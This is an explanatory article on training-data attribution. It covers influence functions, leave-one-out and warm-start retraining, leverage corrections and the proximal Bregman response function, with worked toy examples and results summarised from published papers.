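# Counterfactual questions that training-data attribution tries to answer

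## What is training-data attribution asking?

Training-data attribution studies how the examples a machine-learning model learned from affect what the model does. A method starts from a trained model and one of its behaviours, such as an answer or an error, and scores each training example for its effect on that behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists data selection, tracing where a model got a fact, defence against tampered data and markets for data among the uses. The scored unit can be a single word, a whole document or an entire collection, though most work scores individual examples.

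The idea comes from statistics. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used the first derivative of a statistical estimate to study how it responds to small changes in the data. By the time of Cook (1986), statisticians were diagnosing models both by deleting a case and by changing its weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to neural networks and asked what would happen "if we did not have this training point", which is the usual form of the question.

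The question becomes less clear when applied to a real case. Suppose a language model completes the sentence "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and someone asks which training pages are responsible. They might be asking whether the model would still produce "Warsaw" if the developers had left out one page, such as an encyclopedia entry on Poland, and trained it again. It almost certainly would, because thousands of other pages state the same fact. The entry therefore gets a score near zero, and by the same reasoning so does every other page.

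Or the person might mean all of those pages together. If the developers had removed every page that names the capital, the model might well have failed, even though removing any single page would have made no difference. A statistician might ask how fast the probability of "Warsaw" would have risen if the entry had counted for slightly more in training. That rate can be positive even for a page whose removal would never change the model's answer. A reader who only wants to check the fact may be asking for any page that states it, even one that was not in the training data. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers on citation and researchers on training data both call their work "attribution" while doing separate things.

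### The vocabulary

The *training set* is the set of examples a model learns from. The model is a long list of numbers, its *parameters* or weights, which determine the output for any input. Its *loss* on an example measures how badly it predicts that example. For a language model, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the next word is "Warsaw", a probability of 0.9 for that word gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69.

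The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if only that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient for each successive batch of examples. A *training run* is the whole sequence from the initial parameters to the finished model. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Runs on the same data with different seeds generally produce different models. The *query* is the input, or the input and output together, that needs explaining. Here it is the sentence about Poland with "Warsaw" at the end.

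### Behaviour, intervention, training process

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence score has no definite meaning until someone has settled three things. One is the behaviour B, a rule that turns a model into a single number for the query, such as its loss or the probability of "Warsaw". (Such a rule is also called a measurement function.) Another is the intervention P, the imagined change to the training data. The last is the counterfactual training process T, the procedure that turns the changed data into a changed model. Given all three, the influence of training example k on query q is

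I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ) ]

where θ stands for the parameters of the actual model and θₖ for those of the model that T produces after the intervention on example k. The E denotes an average over whatever randomness there is in training or evaluation.

In an invented example, B is the probability of "Warsaw", and the actual model gives it 0.92. The developers delete the encyclopedia entry, retrain under several seeds, and find an average of 0.918. The entry's influence is −0.002, and under deletion a negative sign means that the page supported the answer. If they delete every page that names the capital and the average falls to 0.35, the influence of the whole set is −0.57. If they had given the entry extra weight instead of deleting it, its score would have been positive, which is why papers often flip signs before comparing methods.

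Choosing the intervention doesn't settle T, the way the changed model is produced. After deleting the entry, one could train a new model from scratch, continue training from the finished weights, or make one small correction to the finished model, and each gives a different number. The scheme doesn't cover a reader who wants a page to check, because that request involves no changed model.

Li and colleagues sort the common methods by the choices each one implies:

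| Method | Behaviour measured (B) | Change to the data (P) | How the changed model arises (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Model's raw output on the query | Add an artificial objective built from the example | One small update |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One small update |
| Trajectory methods | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Effects accumulated along the training run |
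| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimisation close to the existing model |
| Leave-one-out | Whatever behaviour is of interest | Remove the example | Training again |

Feature similarity compares the model's internal representation of the query with its representation of a training example, usually by a dot product. Li and colleagues show that the result is the exact answer to a rather contrived counterfactual question, even though nobody who computes it imagines any retraining. Suppose the whole model is frozen except a final linear layer with weights w, so that the output on input x is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation. One gradient step of size η that pushes up the output on training input xₖ, whatever its label, changes the weights to w + ηφ(xₖ). The output on the query q then rises by exactly η φ(q)·φ(xₖ).

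Representation similarity doesn't use the training label, so a page that gives Kraków as the capital of Poland could score about as high as one that gives Warsaw. When Li and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the images in a training set and then tried to find them, representation similarity scored 0.216, compared with 0.198 for random picking.

Gradient similarity uses the label, because it starts from the training loss. The example's gradient gives the direction in which a training step on that example would move the parameters, and the gradient of B gives the effect of that move on the query. Up to a sign and a step size, the score is the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn, a trajectory method from 2020, sums these products over checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate at the time. Influence functions put the inverse of the matrix of the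 loss's second derivatives between the two gradients, which accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. Leave-one-out retrains the model without the example instead of comparing gradients, but hardly anyone has enough compute to do this for a large model.

### Inaccurate scores and scores for a different question

Statisticians separate the *estimand*, the quantity someone wants to know, from the *estimator*, the calculation that approximates it. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree because at least one of them approximates a shared estimand badly, or because they have different estimands. Li and colleagues call the first case approximation error and the second specification mismatch.

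A model small enough to work out by hand can illustrate both. It predicts how long a journey takes by adding the average train time and the average bus time. Its training set holds 100 train records that average 30 minutes and two bus records, of 19 and 21 minutes, so it predicts 50 minutes. We can compare a 33-minute train record with the 21-minute bus record.

Suppose the intervention counts a record one extra time, and training is a single gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error. The train record then raises the prediction by 0.3 minutes and the bus record raises it by 0.1. If the intervention instead deletes the record and the model trains afresh, losing the train record lowers the prediction by 0.03 minutes, because 99 others keep the average nearly unchanged. Losing the bus record lowers it by a full minute. The train record is therefore three times as influential as the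 bus record under the first specification, but the bus record is 33 times as influential as the train record under the second. These figures are exact apart from rounding, so the disagreement comes from the specifications.

Suppose we keep the single gradient step, and let B be the loss on a journey that took 51.5 minutes. One estimator that needs little compute multiplies the slope of the loss at the current prediction by the distance the prediction moves. With a step of 0.1, it estimates that the train record lowers the loss by 0.45, close to the true fall of 0.405. With a step of 1, the train record moves the prediction from 50 to 53, which is as far above the truth as 50 was below it, so the loss does not change. The estimator still gives a fall of 4.5. For the bus record it gives 1.5, where the true fall is 1.0. So it ranks the train record above the bus record, although only the bus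 record lowers the loss. Recomputing the loss at the new prediction would fix this error, but no improvement in the arithmetic would reconcile the two rankings in the previous paragraph.

Li and colleagues looked for both effects in real data. They used a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, because such a model has a single best solution and they could compute the changed models accurately. They compared rankings of the training examples with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings from one gradient step and five gradient steps were almost identical (τ = 0.957), but the rankings from one gradient step and re-optimisation were nearly unrelated (τ = 0.043). Changing the behaviour being measured from the loss to the model's raw score for the query's class also changed the ranking,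 which had a τ of 0.408 with the original.

The 0.043 may partly reflect damping, a constant that stabilises the matrix inversion. The re-optimised response used a damping constant a hundred times the model's own regularisation strength. But a large gap is still to be expected, for the reason shown in the journey example, and a small neural network on photographs gave a similar figure, 0.058. Approximation error also behaved as it does in the toy model. With the specification held fixed, estimates of the change in loss moved further from the exact values as the step grew, while estimates of the raw score, which is linear in this model's parameters, stayed close.

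If two methods share a specification but disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate. Finding out which requires a reference value computed under the same specification. Such values are usually unavailable for large language models, so a clear statement of B, P and T may be the only guide to what a ranking means.

Whether a method answers the wrong question or approximates the right one depends on the question the user has specified. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) counts any gap between a method's formula and the model's actual training as error, including differences in optimiser, batch composition, data order or learning-rate schedule, and finds that optimiser differences are the most damaging. If a model trained with a more elaborate optimiser, a formula that assumes plain gradient descent is inaccurate for a user asking how that run would have gone, but it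 may be perfectly good for one who only wants the effect of a single plain gradient step.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, also thinks that disputes in this area are mostly about which counterfactual people are studying, but divides the question slightly differently, into what gets changed, what happens to later data, and which quantity gets evaluated. The second part is easy to overlook because deleting a page about Poland leaves the rest of the web as it was. But in reinforcement learning, including some of the later training of language models, the model's behaviour determines what data it sees next.

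Rege gives the example of an algorithm that picks one of two options, gets a reward, updates itself and picks again. Asking what would change if the first result had counted for less could mean keeping the second round as it happened or letting the altered algorithm choose again. These interpretations are equivalent when the training set is fixed, but here they can differ, and Rege constructs a case in which the effect has opposite signs under the two. Rege also proves that, in general, no amount of replaying the recorded data can show what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen again.

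### Corroborative, game-theoretic and predictive attribution

A 2024 tutorial at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, divides attribution more broadly, by purpose. Its notes, *Data Attribution at Scale* (Ilyas, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024), concentrate on "predictive" attribution and distinguish it from corroborative and game-theoretic attribution. *Data Attribution*, a set of reading-group slides by Cherian, gives an example of each: generating citations is corroborative, the Data Shapley method is game-theoretic, and influence functions are predictive. The tutorial's last chapter, *IV: Data attribution in the wild*, explains what an example's "importance" could mean for each kind. In corroborative attribution it could mean the example's closeness to the query, in game-theoretic attribution its fair share of the credit for the model's overall performance, and in predictive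 attribution the effect that including it in training had on the prediction.

This does not fully match the scheme of Li and colleagues. The tutorial treats similarity to the query as corroborative and unrelated to the particular model, while Li and colleagues treat it as influence under an unusual T. Both descriptions are correct. The difference is whether anyone cares about the one-step update that the similarity score equals, and most people who ask about Warsaw surely do not.

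Predictive attribution also covers changes other than removing one example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the aim as predicting, without retraining, how a chosen metric would have come out on a different training set. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) represents a choice of training data as a string x with one entry per example, which is +1 if the example is included and −1 if it is left out. If f(x) is the output of a model trained on that choice, the task is to find scores a₁, a₂, … such that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … is close to f(x). Deleting one page about Poland changes one entry from +1 to −1, so the prediction changes by −2 times that page's score. Deleting every page about Poland changes the prediction by the sum of these amounts, which is accurate only to the extent that the effects of separate pages add up.

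## How does changing an example's weight slightly differ from deleting it?

Most people who ask what a training example did want to know how the model would differ without it. An influence function instead gives the rate at which the model changes as the example's weight in training changes slightly. Multiplying that rate by the weight change in a full deletion gives an estimate of the deletion's effect. For a simple model with a single best solution, researchers can compute both the estimate and the true effect, and see exactly how they differ.

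### The derivation

Koh and Liang start with training examples z₁, …, zₙ and a model whose parameters θ minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

The loss L includes any regularisation (a penalty on large parameters). The analysis assumes that R curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, so that exactly one set of parameters, θ̂, minimises it. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, meets this condition when regularised, but neural networks generally do not.

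Now give one example z some extra weight ε, so that the model minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Call the new minimiser θ(ε), with θ(0) = θ̂. Every example already has weight 1/n, so ε = −1/n removes z completely and ε = +1/n counts it twice. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the left side stays at zero as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero too:

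[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Here ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, which describes how sharply a function curves. At ε = 0 the second term in the brackets vanishes. Writing H for ∇²R(θ̂) and solving gives the influence function:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a distance. The same pull moves the model a long way where the average loss is nearly flat and only a little where it is steep. To get from parameters to a query q, multiply by the slope of the query's loss (the chain rule):

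dL(q, θ(ε))/dε = −∇L(q, θ̂)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying this by −1/n gives (1/n)∇L(q, θ̂)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), an estimate of how much deleting z would change the loss on the query. If it is positive, deleting z would raise the loss, so z was helping.

Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to added weight, so a helpful example has a negative score until they multiply by −1/n. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) removes weight instead, so the minus sign disappears. Some papers also use the total loss instead of the average, which moves the factor 1/n into the Hessian. Anyone comparing scores from two papers has to check both the sign and which loss they use.

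The formula takes much less computation than measuring deletion directly, which requires retraining the model once per training example. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹∇L(q, θ̂) once for each query, without writing out the full Hessian, and then take one dot product per training example.

### The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, and the loss ½(x − θ)² on each number x. The best θ is the mean, which is 4 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. To estimate the effect of deleting the 10, we start with its gradient at θ = 4, which is 4 − 10 = −6. Every example has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1 and dθ/dε = 6, where ε is the change in the 10's weight. Each example has weight 1/4 in the average loss, so deleting the 10 means setting ε = −1/4. The predicted change in θ is therefore −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

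In this model, changing the example's weight by ε moves the mean by exactly 6ε/(1 + ε), while the influence function predicts 6ε.

| Times the 10 counts | Exact mean | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.20 | 5.50 |
| 1.1 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| 1 (as trained) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| 0 (deleted) | 2.00 | 2.50 |

For small changes, the two columns agree to two decimal places. For deletion, the estimate is −1.5 but the true change is −2, because H includes the loss curvature from all four numbers. Deleting the 10 removes a quarter of that curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining 3/4 gives −2.

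The influence function underestimates the effect of deleting any of the four numbers by a quarter, whether or not the number is an outlier like 10. Deleting the 3, for example, raises the mean by 0.333, but the influence function predicts 0.25. The shortfall is always a quarter because each number contributes equally to the curvature. So in this model the influence function ranks the examples correctly by the effect of deleting them, but underestimates the size of each effect.

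Predicting a query's loss adds another error. Suppose the query is the number 5. Its loss is 0.5 when θ = 4 and 4.5 when θ = 2, so deleting the 10 raises the loss by 4. The influence function predicts a rise of 1.5. Correcting the parameter change from −1.5 to −2 brings the prediction only to 2, and the remaining error of 2 comes from approximating the curved loss with a straight line. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) separates the errors in the same way: for a quadratic loss, the corrected parameter change is exact, and the straight-line treatment of the loss is the only approximation left.

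### Leverage

Statisticians call an example's share of the curvature its *leverage*, h. In least-squares regression, where the prediction is x·θ, let A be the sum of the matrices xxᵀ over all training examples. The leverage of example i is hᵢ = xᵢ·A⁻¹xᵢ. If eᵢ is its residual, the observed value minus the prediction, then the influence function estimates the effect of deletion as

−A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ,

while the exact effect is

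−A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

The correction follows from a standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after removing one example's contribution: (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = A⁻¹x/(1 − h). For the four numbers, x is always 1 and A is 4, so h = 1/4.

In the journey-time model, each of the 100 train records has a leverage of 1/100, and each of the two bus records has a leverage of 1/2. For the train record 3 minutes above its average, the influence function predicts that deletion lowers the estimate by 0.03 minutes, which is almost exactly right. For the bus record 1 minute above its average, it predicts 0.5 minutes, but the true figure is 1. The influence function ranks these two records correctly, but it can get the order wrong. It would predict 0.6 minutes for a train record 60 minutes above average and so rank it above the bus record, although deleting it would change the prediction by only 0.61 minutes,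 compared with 1 minute for the bus record. If there were only one bus record, its leverage would be 1 and the correction would be infinite, because the model could not estimate bus times without that record.

Leverages in a least-squares model add up to the number of parameters, p, so the average is p/n. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the influence function would miss about 0.1% of a typical deletion's effect. With 5,000 parameters, it would miss half. Regularisation reduces this error because the penalty adds curvature that deleting an example doesn't remove.

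Outside least squares, low leverage isn't quite enough for a small weight change to predict the effect of deletion. The curvature changes as the parameters move, so the example must also not move them far. Koh and Liang tested such predictions on a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images, 7,840 parameters and some regularisation. They took the 500 images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified digit, deleted them one at a time and retrained after each deletion. The predicted changes in that digit's loss closely matched the actual changes.

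They also found a case where the formula failed. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to a corner and then stays flat at zero. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of deletion. When they replaced the corner with a very tight curve for the influence calculation alone, keeping the trained weights, the correlation with actual retraining reached 0.95. The failure can be much worse for neural networks. Bae and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 for a logistic regression and 0.032 for a small network, though much of that gap comes from how "retraining" is defined.

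### The Newton step and rescaled influence functions

The leverage error enters the derivation at an identifiable point, where setting ε to zero removes ε∇²L(z) from the brackets. Keeping that term and setting ε = −1/n gives

θ̂ + (1/n) [H − (1/n)∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The matrix in brackets is the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples. The formula takes one step of Newton's method, which approximates a function by a quadratic at the current point and moves to the quadratic's minimum. If the loss is quadratic, this step gives exactly the retrained model. For the four numbers, it gives 4 − 2 = 2. Daryl Pregibon found in 1981 that one step was also accurate for deleting one case from a logistic regression.

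The Newton step needs a new matrix inverse for each deletion, but logistic regression and similar models allow a shortcut. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, recommend it as a general replacement for the ordinary influence function. They multiply each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), as in least squares. For logistic regression, h = ŷ(1 − ŷ) x·H⁻¹x, where ŷ is the predicted probability and H is now the Hessian of the total loss. For a single example, the result equals the Newton step. For a set of examples, they add up the corrected influences, which preserves the additivity of influence functions.

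In one test of the correction, a single mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled as a truck, was added to the 9,600 ordinary training images of a logistic regression with 2,048 features. The ordinary and rescaled scores each predicted how removing the picture would change the model's output on that same picture. The rescaled scores were close to the true changes, while the ordinary ones tended to be too small. This matters for finding tampered data, because an example that the model has to change a lot to fit can have high leverage, and the ordinary score understates its effect.

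In further tests, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Ordinary influence functions were accurate when there were many more examples than features, and became less accurate as the training set shrank. On a dataset with 1,800 images and 2,048 features, the ordinary and rescaled methods agreed only under strong regularisation. The rescaled method multiplies each example's ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. Because this factor is always above 1, ordinary influence functions usually underestimate the effect of deletion, though they still rank examples well when the leverages are all similar. The leverages evidently varied too much on pictures of cats and dogs, where even the order of the predicted effects was wrong. All of these models were logistic regressions on fixed features, and the rescaled method still needs the inverse Hessian, which can't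 be computed for a large neural network without further approximation.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives how fast the errors shrink for logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs, with d features and many more than d² examples. Deleting one random example from n moves the parameters by about √d/n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is of order d^(3/2)/n² for the influence function and d/n² for the Newton step. Relative to the actual change, the influence function is off by about d/n, which is the average leverage, and the Newton step by about √d/n. With 100 features and a million examples, these relative errors are only about one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The choice of method matters once the number of features approaches the number of examples. The proof doesn't cover that range, but the earlier experiments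 do.

### Adding, duplicating and relabelling

An influence function uses the same slope for adding and removing weight, so for the number 10 it predicts a change of −1.5 for deletion and +1.5 for a second copy. The true changes are −2 and +1.2. A second copy adds curvature to the loss as well as gradient, so the correction factor becomes 1/(1 + h). The influence function ignores this change in curvature, which is why it overestimates the effect of duplication and underestimates the effect of deletion. Deciding whether to remove repeated web pages therefore requires a different number from deciding whether to drop a page altogether, though the uncorrected formula gives the same number for both with the sign reversed.

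Adding an example that was never in the training set works like duplicating an existing one, with the new example's gradient in the formula. But its h can be larger than 1, because the training set may contain nothing similar, so the estimated effect of adding a single example can be far too large.

Relabelling keeps the example and changes what it teaches. Koh and Liang treat this as moving weight from the old version z to the new version z′, so the estimated change in the parameters is

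−(1/n) H⁻¹[∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)].

(Their paper describes the swap correctly but prints the estimate with the opposite sign.) Suppose the 10 was a typing error for 6. The gradients are −2 for the 6 and −6 for the 10, so their difference is 4 and the predicted change in the mean is −1, which matches the corrected mean of 3. In least squares, this estimate is exact when only the label changes, because the curvature depends on the inputs, not the labels. The influence function therefore predicts the effect of correcting the 10 exactly, though it misses a quarter of the effect of deleting it.

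Deleting a wrong label and correcting it also have different results, here a mean of 2 and a mean of 3. In practice, people often don't distinguish between them. In one experiment, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then ranked the emails by how much removing each one was estimated to change the loss on that same email. Inspecting the emails in that order and correcting the flipped labels repaired the dataset faster than checking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest loss. The deletion estimates were good enough for choosing which emails to inspect, although they did not measure the benefit of correcting them.

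The input can change instead of the label. Koh and Liang used the formula to find changes to training photographs, too small to see, that would most damage the model's prediction for a chosen test photograph of a dog or a fish. They retrained the top layer of the network after each round of changes. For 335 of the 591 test photographs that the model had originally classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training photographs was enough to flip the prediction. In many of these cases, deleting that photograph would have been a much weaker intervention, because altering it lets an attacker choose its new effect on the model as well as remove the old one.

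### Exact rankings on FashionMNIST

The experiment by Li and colleagues on pictures of clothing shows how much these differences matter for ranking, which the four-number model can't show because all its leverages are equal. They trained their regularised logistic regression on 20,000 pictures until the gradient was practically zero, then ranked 1,000 candidate training examples for each of 1,000 queries. They repeated this with three random seeds. For each candidate, they computed the effects of deleting it and of giving it extra weight α, re-optimising in both cases.

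| Extra weight α | Rank agreement with deletion (Kendall's τ) | Overlap in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% |
| 0.0001 | 0.964 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.914 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 0.842 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |

If the objective averages over the training set, as is usual, an ordinary example has a weight of 0.00005, so the first row adds a fifth of an example and the last adds 2,000 copies. In this model, then, a small change in weight predicts the ranking under deletion very well, and a huge change predicts it poorly. The signs agreed less well than the rankings. Even in the first row, only 78% of the candidates had the same sign under both interventions, after allowing for the fact that one adds weight and the other removes it. This is possibly because deletion slightly changes the balance between the data and the penalty, which would shift all the scores together without changing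 their order.

These shifts are all small compared with the difference between one gradient step and re-optimisation, which have near-zero agreement. Changing the measured behaviour had an intermediate effect, with a τ of 0.747 between ranking by the loss and ranking by the query class's lead over its strongest rival.

Li and colleagues then kept the question the same and varied only the size of the change. They compared the influence function's ranking with the ranking from actually re-optimising after the same upweighting. Agreement fell steadily as α rose from 0.00001 to 0.1, as the table for the four numbers would suggest.

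## Is the comparison with a retrained model or with a small adjustment of the existing one?

Developers can produce a model that lacks one training example by training again without it from the original initial weights (cold-start retraining) or by continuing to train without it from the finished weights (warm-start retraining). For regularised logistic regression, both methods reach the same weights because the loss has a single minimum. An influence function estimates a small change to the finished weights, so it is closer to warm-start retraining, but for logistic regression it predicts the result of cold-start retraining just as well.

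In a neural network, many sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, and the starting point affects which one training finds. Suppose a model has two weights, the prices of a coffee and a cake at a café, and learns them from two receipts, one for a coffee and a cake (£6) and one for a coffee alone (£2). Both prices start at zero, and gradient descent ends with £2 for a coffee and £4 for a cake. If the developers delete the coffee receipt and continue training, nothing changes, because these prices still fit the remaining receipt. If they start again from zero, gradient descent raises both prices equally and stops at £3 each. Deleting the receipt therefore raises the predicted price of a coffee by £1 under cold-start retraining but doesn't change it under warm-start retraining. The influence function also gives zero, because the trained model fits the deleted receipt exactly,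 so the gradient of the loss on that receipt is zero.

### From retraining to an influence estimate in five steps

Bae and colleagues broke the difference between cold-start retraining and an influence estimate into five parts. They started with cold-start retraining and changed the procedure one step at a time until it became the influence calculation. To see what each step does, suppose we train a model with one parameter, θ, on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The parameter should end at their mean, 4, but training starts from below and stops early, at θ = 3. We then delete the 10.

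| Procedure after deleting the 10 | Final θ | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the initial value | 2.00 | |
| Retrain from the trained value | 2.00 | Warm-start gap |
| Also penalise distance from the trained value | 2.25 | Proximity gap |
| Also treat the original training as finished | 1.25 | Non-convergence gap |
| Estimate that result from its slope | 1.60 | Linearization error |
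| Compute the estimate approximately | about 1.60 | Solver error |

The warm-start gap is zero here because only one value of θ is best. In the café model it was £1.

The proximity gap comes from damping. The influence formula requires positive curvature in every direction, but a neural network's loss often has zero or negative curvature in some, so practitioners add a constant λ (0.25 in the table) to the curvature in every direction. This is the same as penalising the squared distance from the trained weights, so a damped influence function estimates where training would end if the model had to stay near its current weights. Bae and colleagues note that stopping training after a limited number of steps has a similar effect when the loss is quadratic.

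Koh and Liang reported better influence estimates from LiSSA than from conjugate gradient, both iterative methods for approximating the inverse Hessian's effect. Bae and colleagues found that the difference arose because the software used a different damping strength for each method, so the two were estimating different quantities.

The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training moves the weights even if nobody deletes any data. Continued training takes θ from 3 to 4 with the 10 and from 3 to 2 without it. The fall from 3 to 2 therefore combines a fall of 2 from the deletion with a rise of 1 from the longer training. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance and remove it by replacing the training loss with a similar one that the trained weights already minimise.

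Linearization error made the influence function underestimate the effect of deleting the 10 from a fully trained model. The linear approximation gives a fall of 1.4, while solving the modified problem exactly gives a fall of 1.75. Solver error arises because methods such as LiSSA stop after a limited number of iterations.

Bae and colleagues use the word "error" only for linearization and the solver, where a better calculation would get closer to the same target. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps would remain even if every calculation were exact, because each gap is between two procedures with different correct results. More accurate arithmetic would therefore still give the wrong answer to a developer who wants to know about retraining from scratch. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also names warm start and non-convergence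 as two large sources of mismatch, and suggests that combining several models can help with warm start.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Making the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence changes, but neither of the approximations, gives the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − ε L(f(θ, x), t) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

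θₛ is the trained weights, f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ, and (x, t) is the input and label of the example to delete. Koh and Liang used ε for weight added to an example, but here it is the weight removed, so ε = 1/N deletes the example completely.

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. D is the *Bregman divergence*,

Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = L(y, tᵢ) − L(yₛ, tᵢ) − ∇L(yₛ, tᵢ)·(y − yₛ),

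which measures how far the loss at the new output y lies above the straight line that touches the loss curve at the old output yₛ. It is zero when the output has not changed and never negative, provided the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. With the loss ½(y − t)², it reduces to ½(y − yₛ)², so the true label drops out. Minimising this term is then the same as training on the model's own predictions in place of the labels, which is why the trained weights count as optimal even if training stopped early.

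The second term rewards a higher loss on the deleted example, which counteracts what the model learned from it. The third term, the damping penalty, keeps the weights near θₛ.

For the number 10 and a trained value of 3, the three terms are ½(θ − 3)², −¼·½(10 − θ)² and ⅛(θ − 3)². Their sum is smallest at θ = 1.25, as in the table.

When an example is fully deleted, the first and second terms for that example combine into a constant push on the model's output, away from the label. The strength of the push is the gradient of the loss at the trained model's output, divided by N. If the model already fits the example exactly, there is no push and the PBRF is the trained model. The PBRF therefore leaves the predicted price of a coffee at £2, while cold-start retraining moves it to £3.

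The PBRF also explains the common practice of replacing the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, which keeps the curvature of the loss in the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs in the weights, so it never has negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the result that the damped Gauss–Newton matrix gives the exact influence for the PBRF, although it gives only an approximation for ordinary retraining. The PBRF is now a standard way to justify influence functions in deep learning, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the classical way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions.

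### How closely influence functions match each target

To test the idea, Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full dataset, then repeated training 20 times, leaving out a different random example each time. Cold-start runs began from the original initial weights. The other procedures began from the trained weights and ran for half the original number of epochs (passes through the data). The researchers estimated influence using LiSSA with the Gauss–Newton matrix.

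The small network for which influence estimates had a correlation of only 0.032 with leave-one-out retraining, against 0.999 for logistic regression, was a multilayer perceptron (a basic fully connected network). Its influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.974 with the PBRF. Bae and colleagues also compared five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

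| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, correlations of 0.4 or -0.4 can easily arise by chance, so the retraining columns mostly show no reliable relationship. The correlations in the PBRF column are far too high to be chance. But the PBRF rank correlations, which matter more for finding the most influential examples, were lower for some networks, at 0.76 for ResNet-20 and only 0.52 for LeNet.

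Bae and colleagues measured each of the five parts as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. For logistic regression, all five rounded to zero. For a multilayer perceptron on FashionMNIST, the warm-start gap was 2.97, the proximity gap 0.39 and the non-convergence gap 0.41, while linearization and solver error were each below 0.01. For a two-layer transformer language model, the three gaps were 58, 31 and 62 respectively, compared with 5 for linearization error and 3 for solver error.

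The relative sizes of these gaps and errors depend on the training setup and the amount of data removed. Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrank all the gaps and errors. Stronger damping reduced linearization and solver error but widened the proximity gap. When Bae and colleagues removed a large share of the data instead of one example, linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap widened, so the good match with the PBRF applies mainly to small deletions.

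The high correlations show that influence functions estimate the PBRF accurately. Bae and colleagues built the PBRF by adding the influence function's own assumptions to retraining, so this accuracy doesn't show that the PBRF is worth estimating. That depends on whether the user cares about small changes to the existing model.

### Why the prediction fades as training continues

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined why influence scores fail to predict the results of retraining. They found five problematic assumptions and concluded that four have workable solutions.

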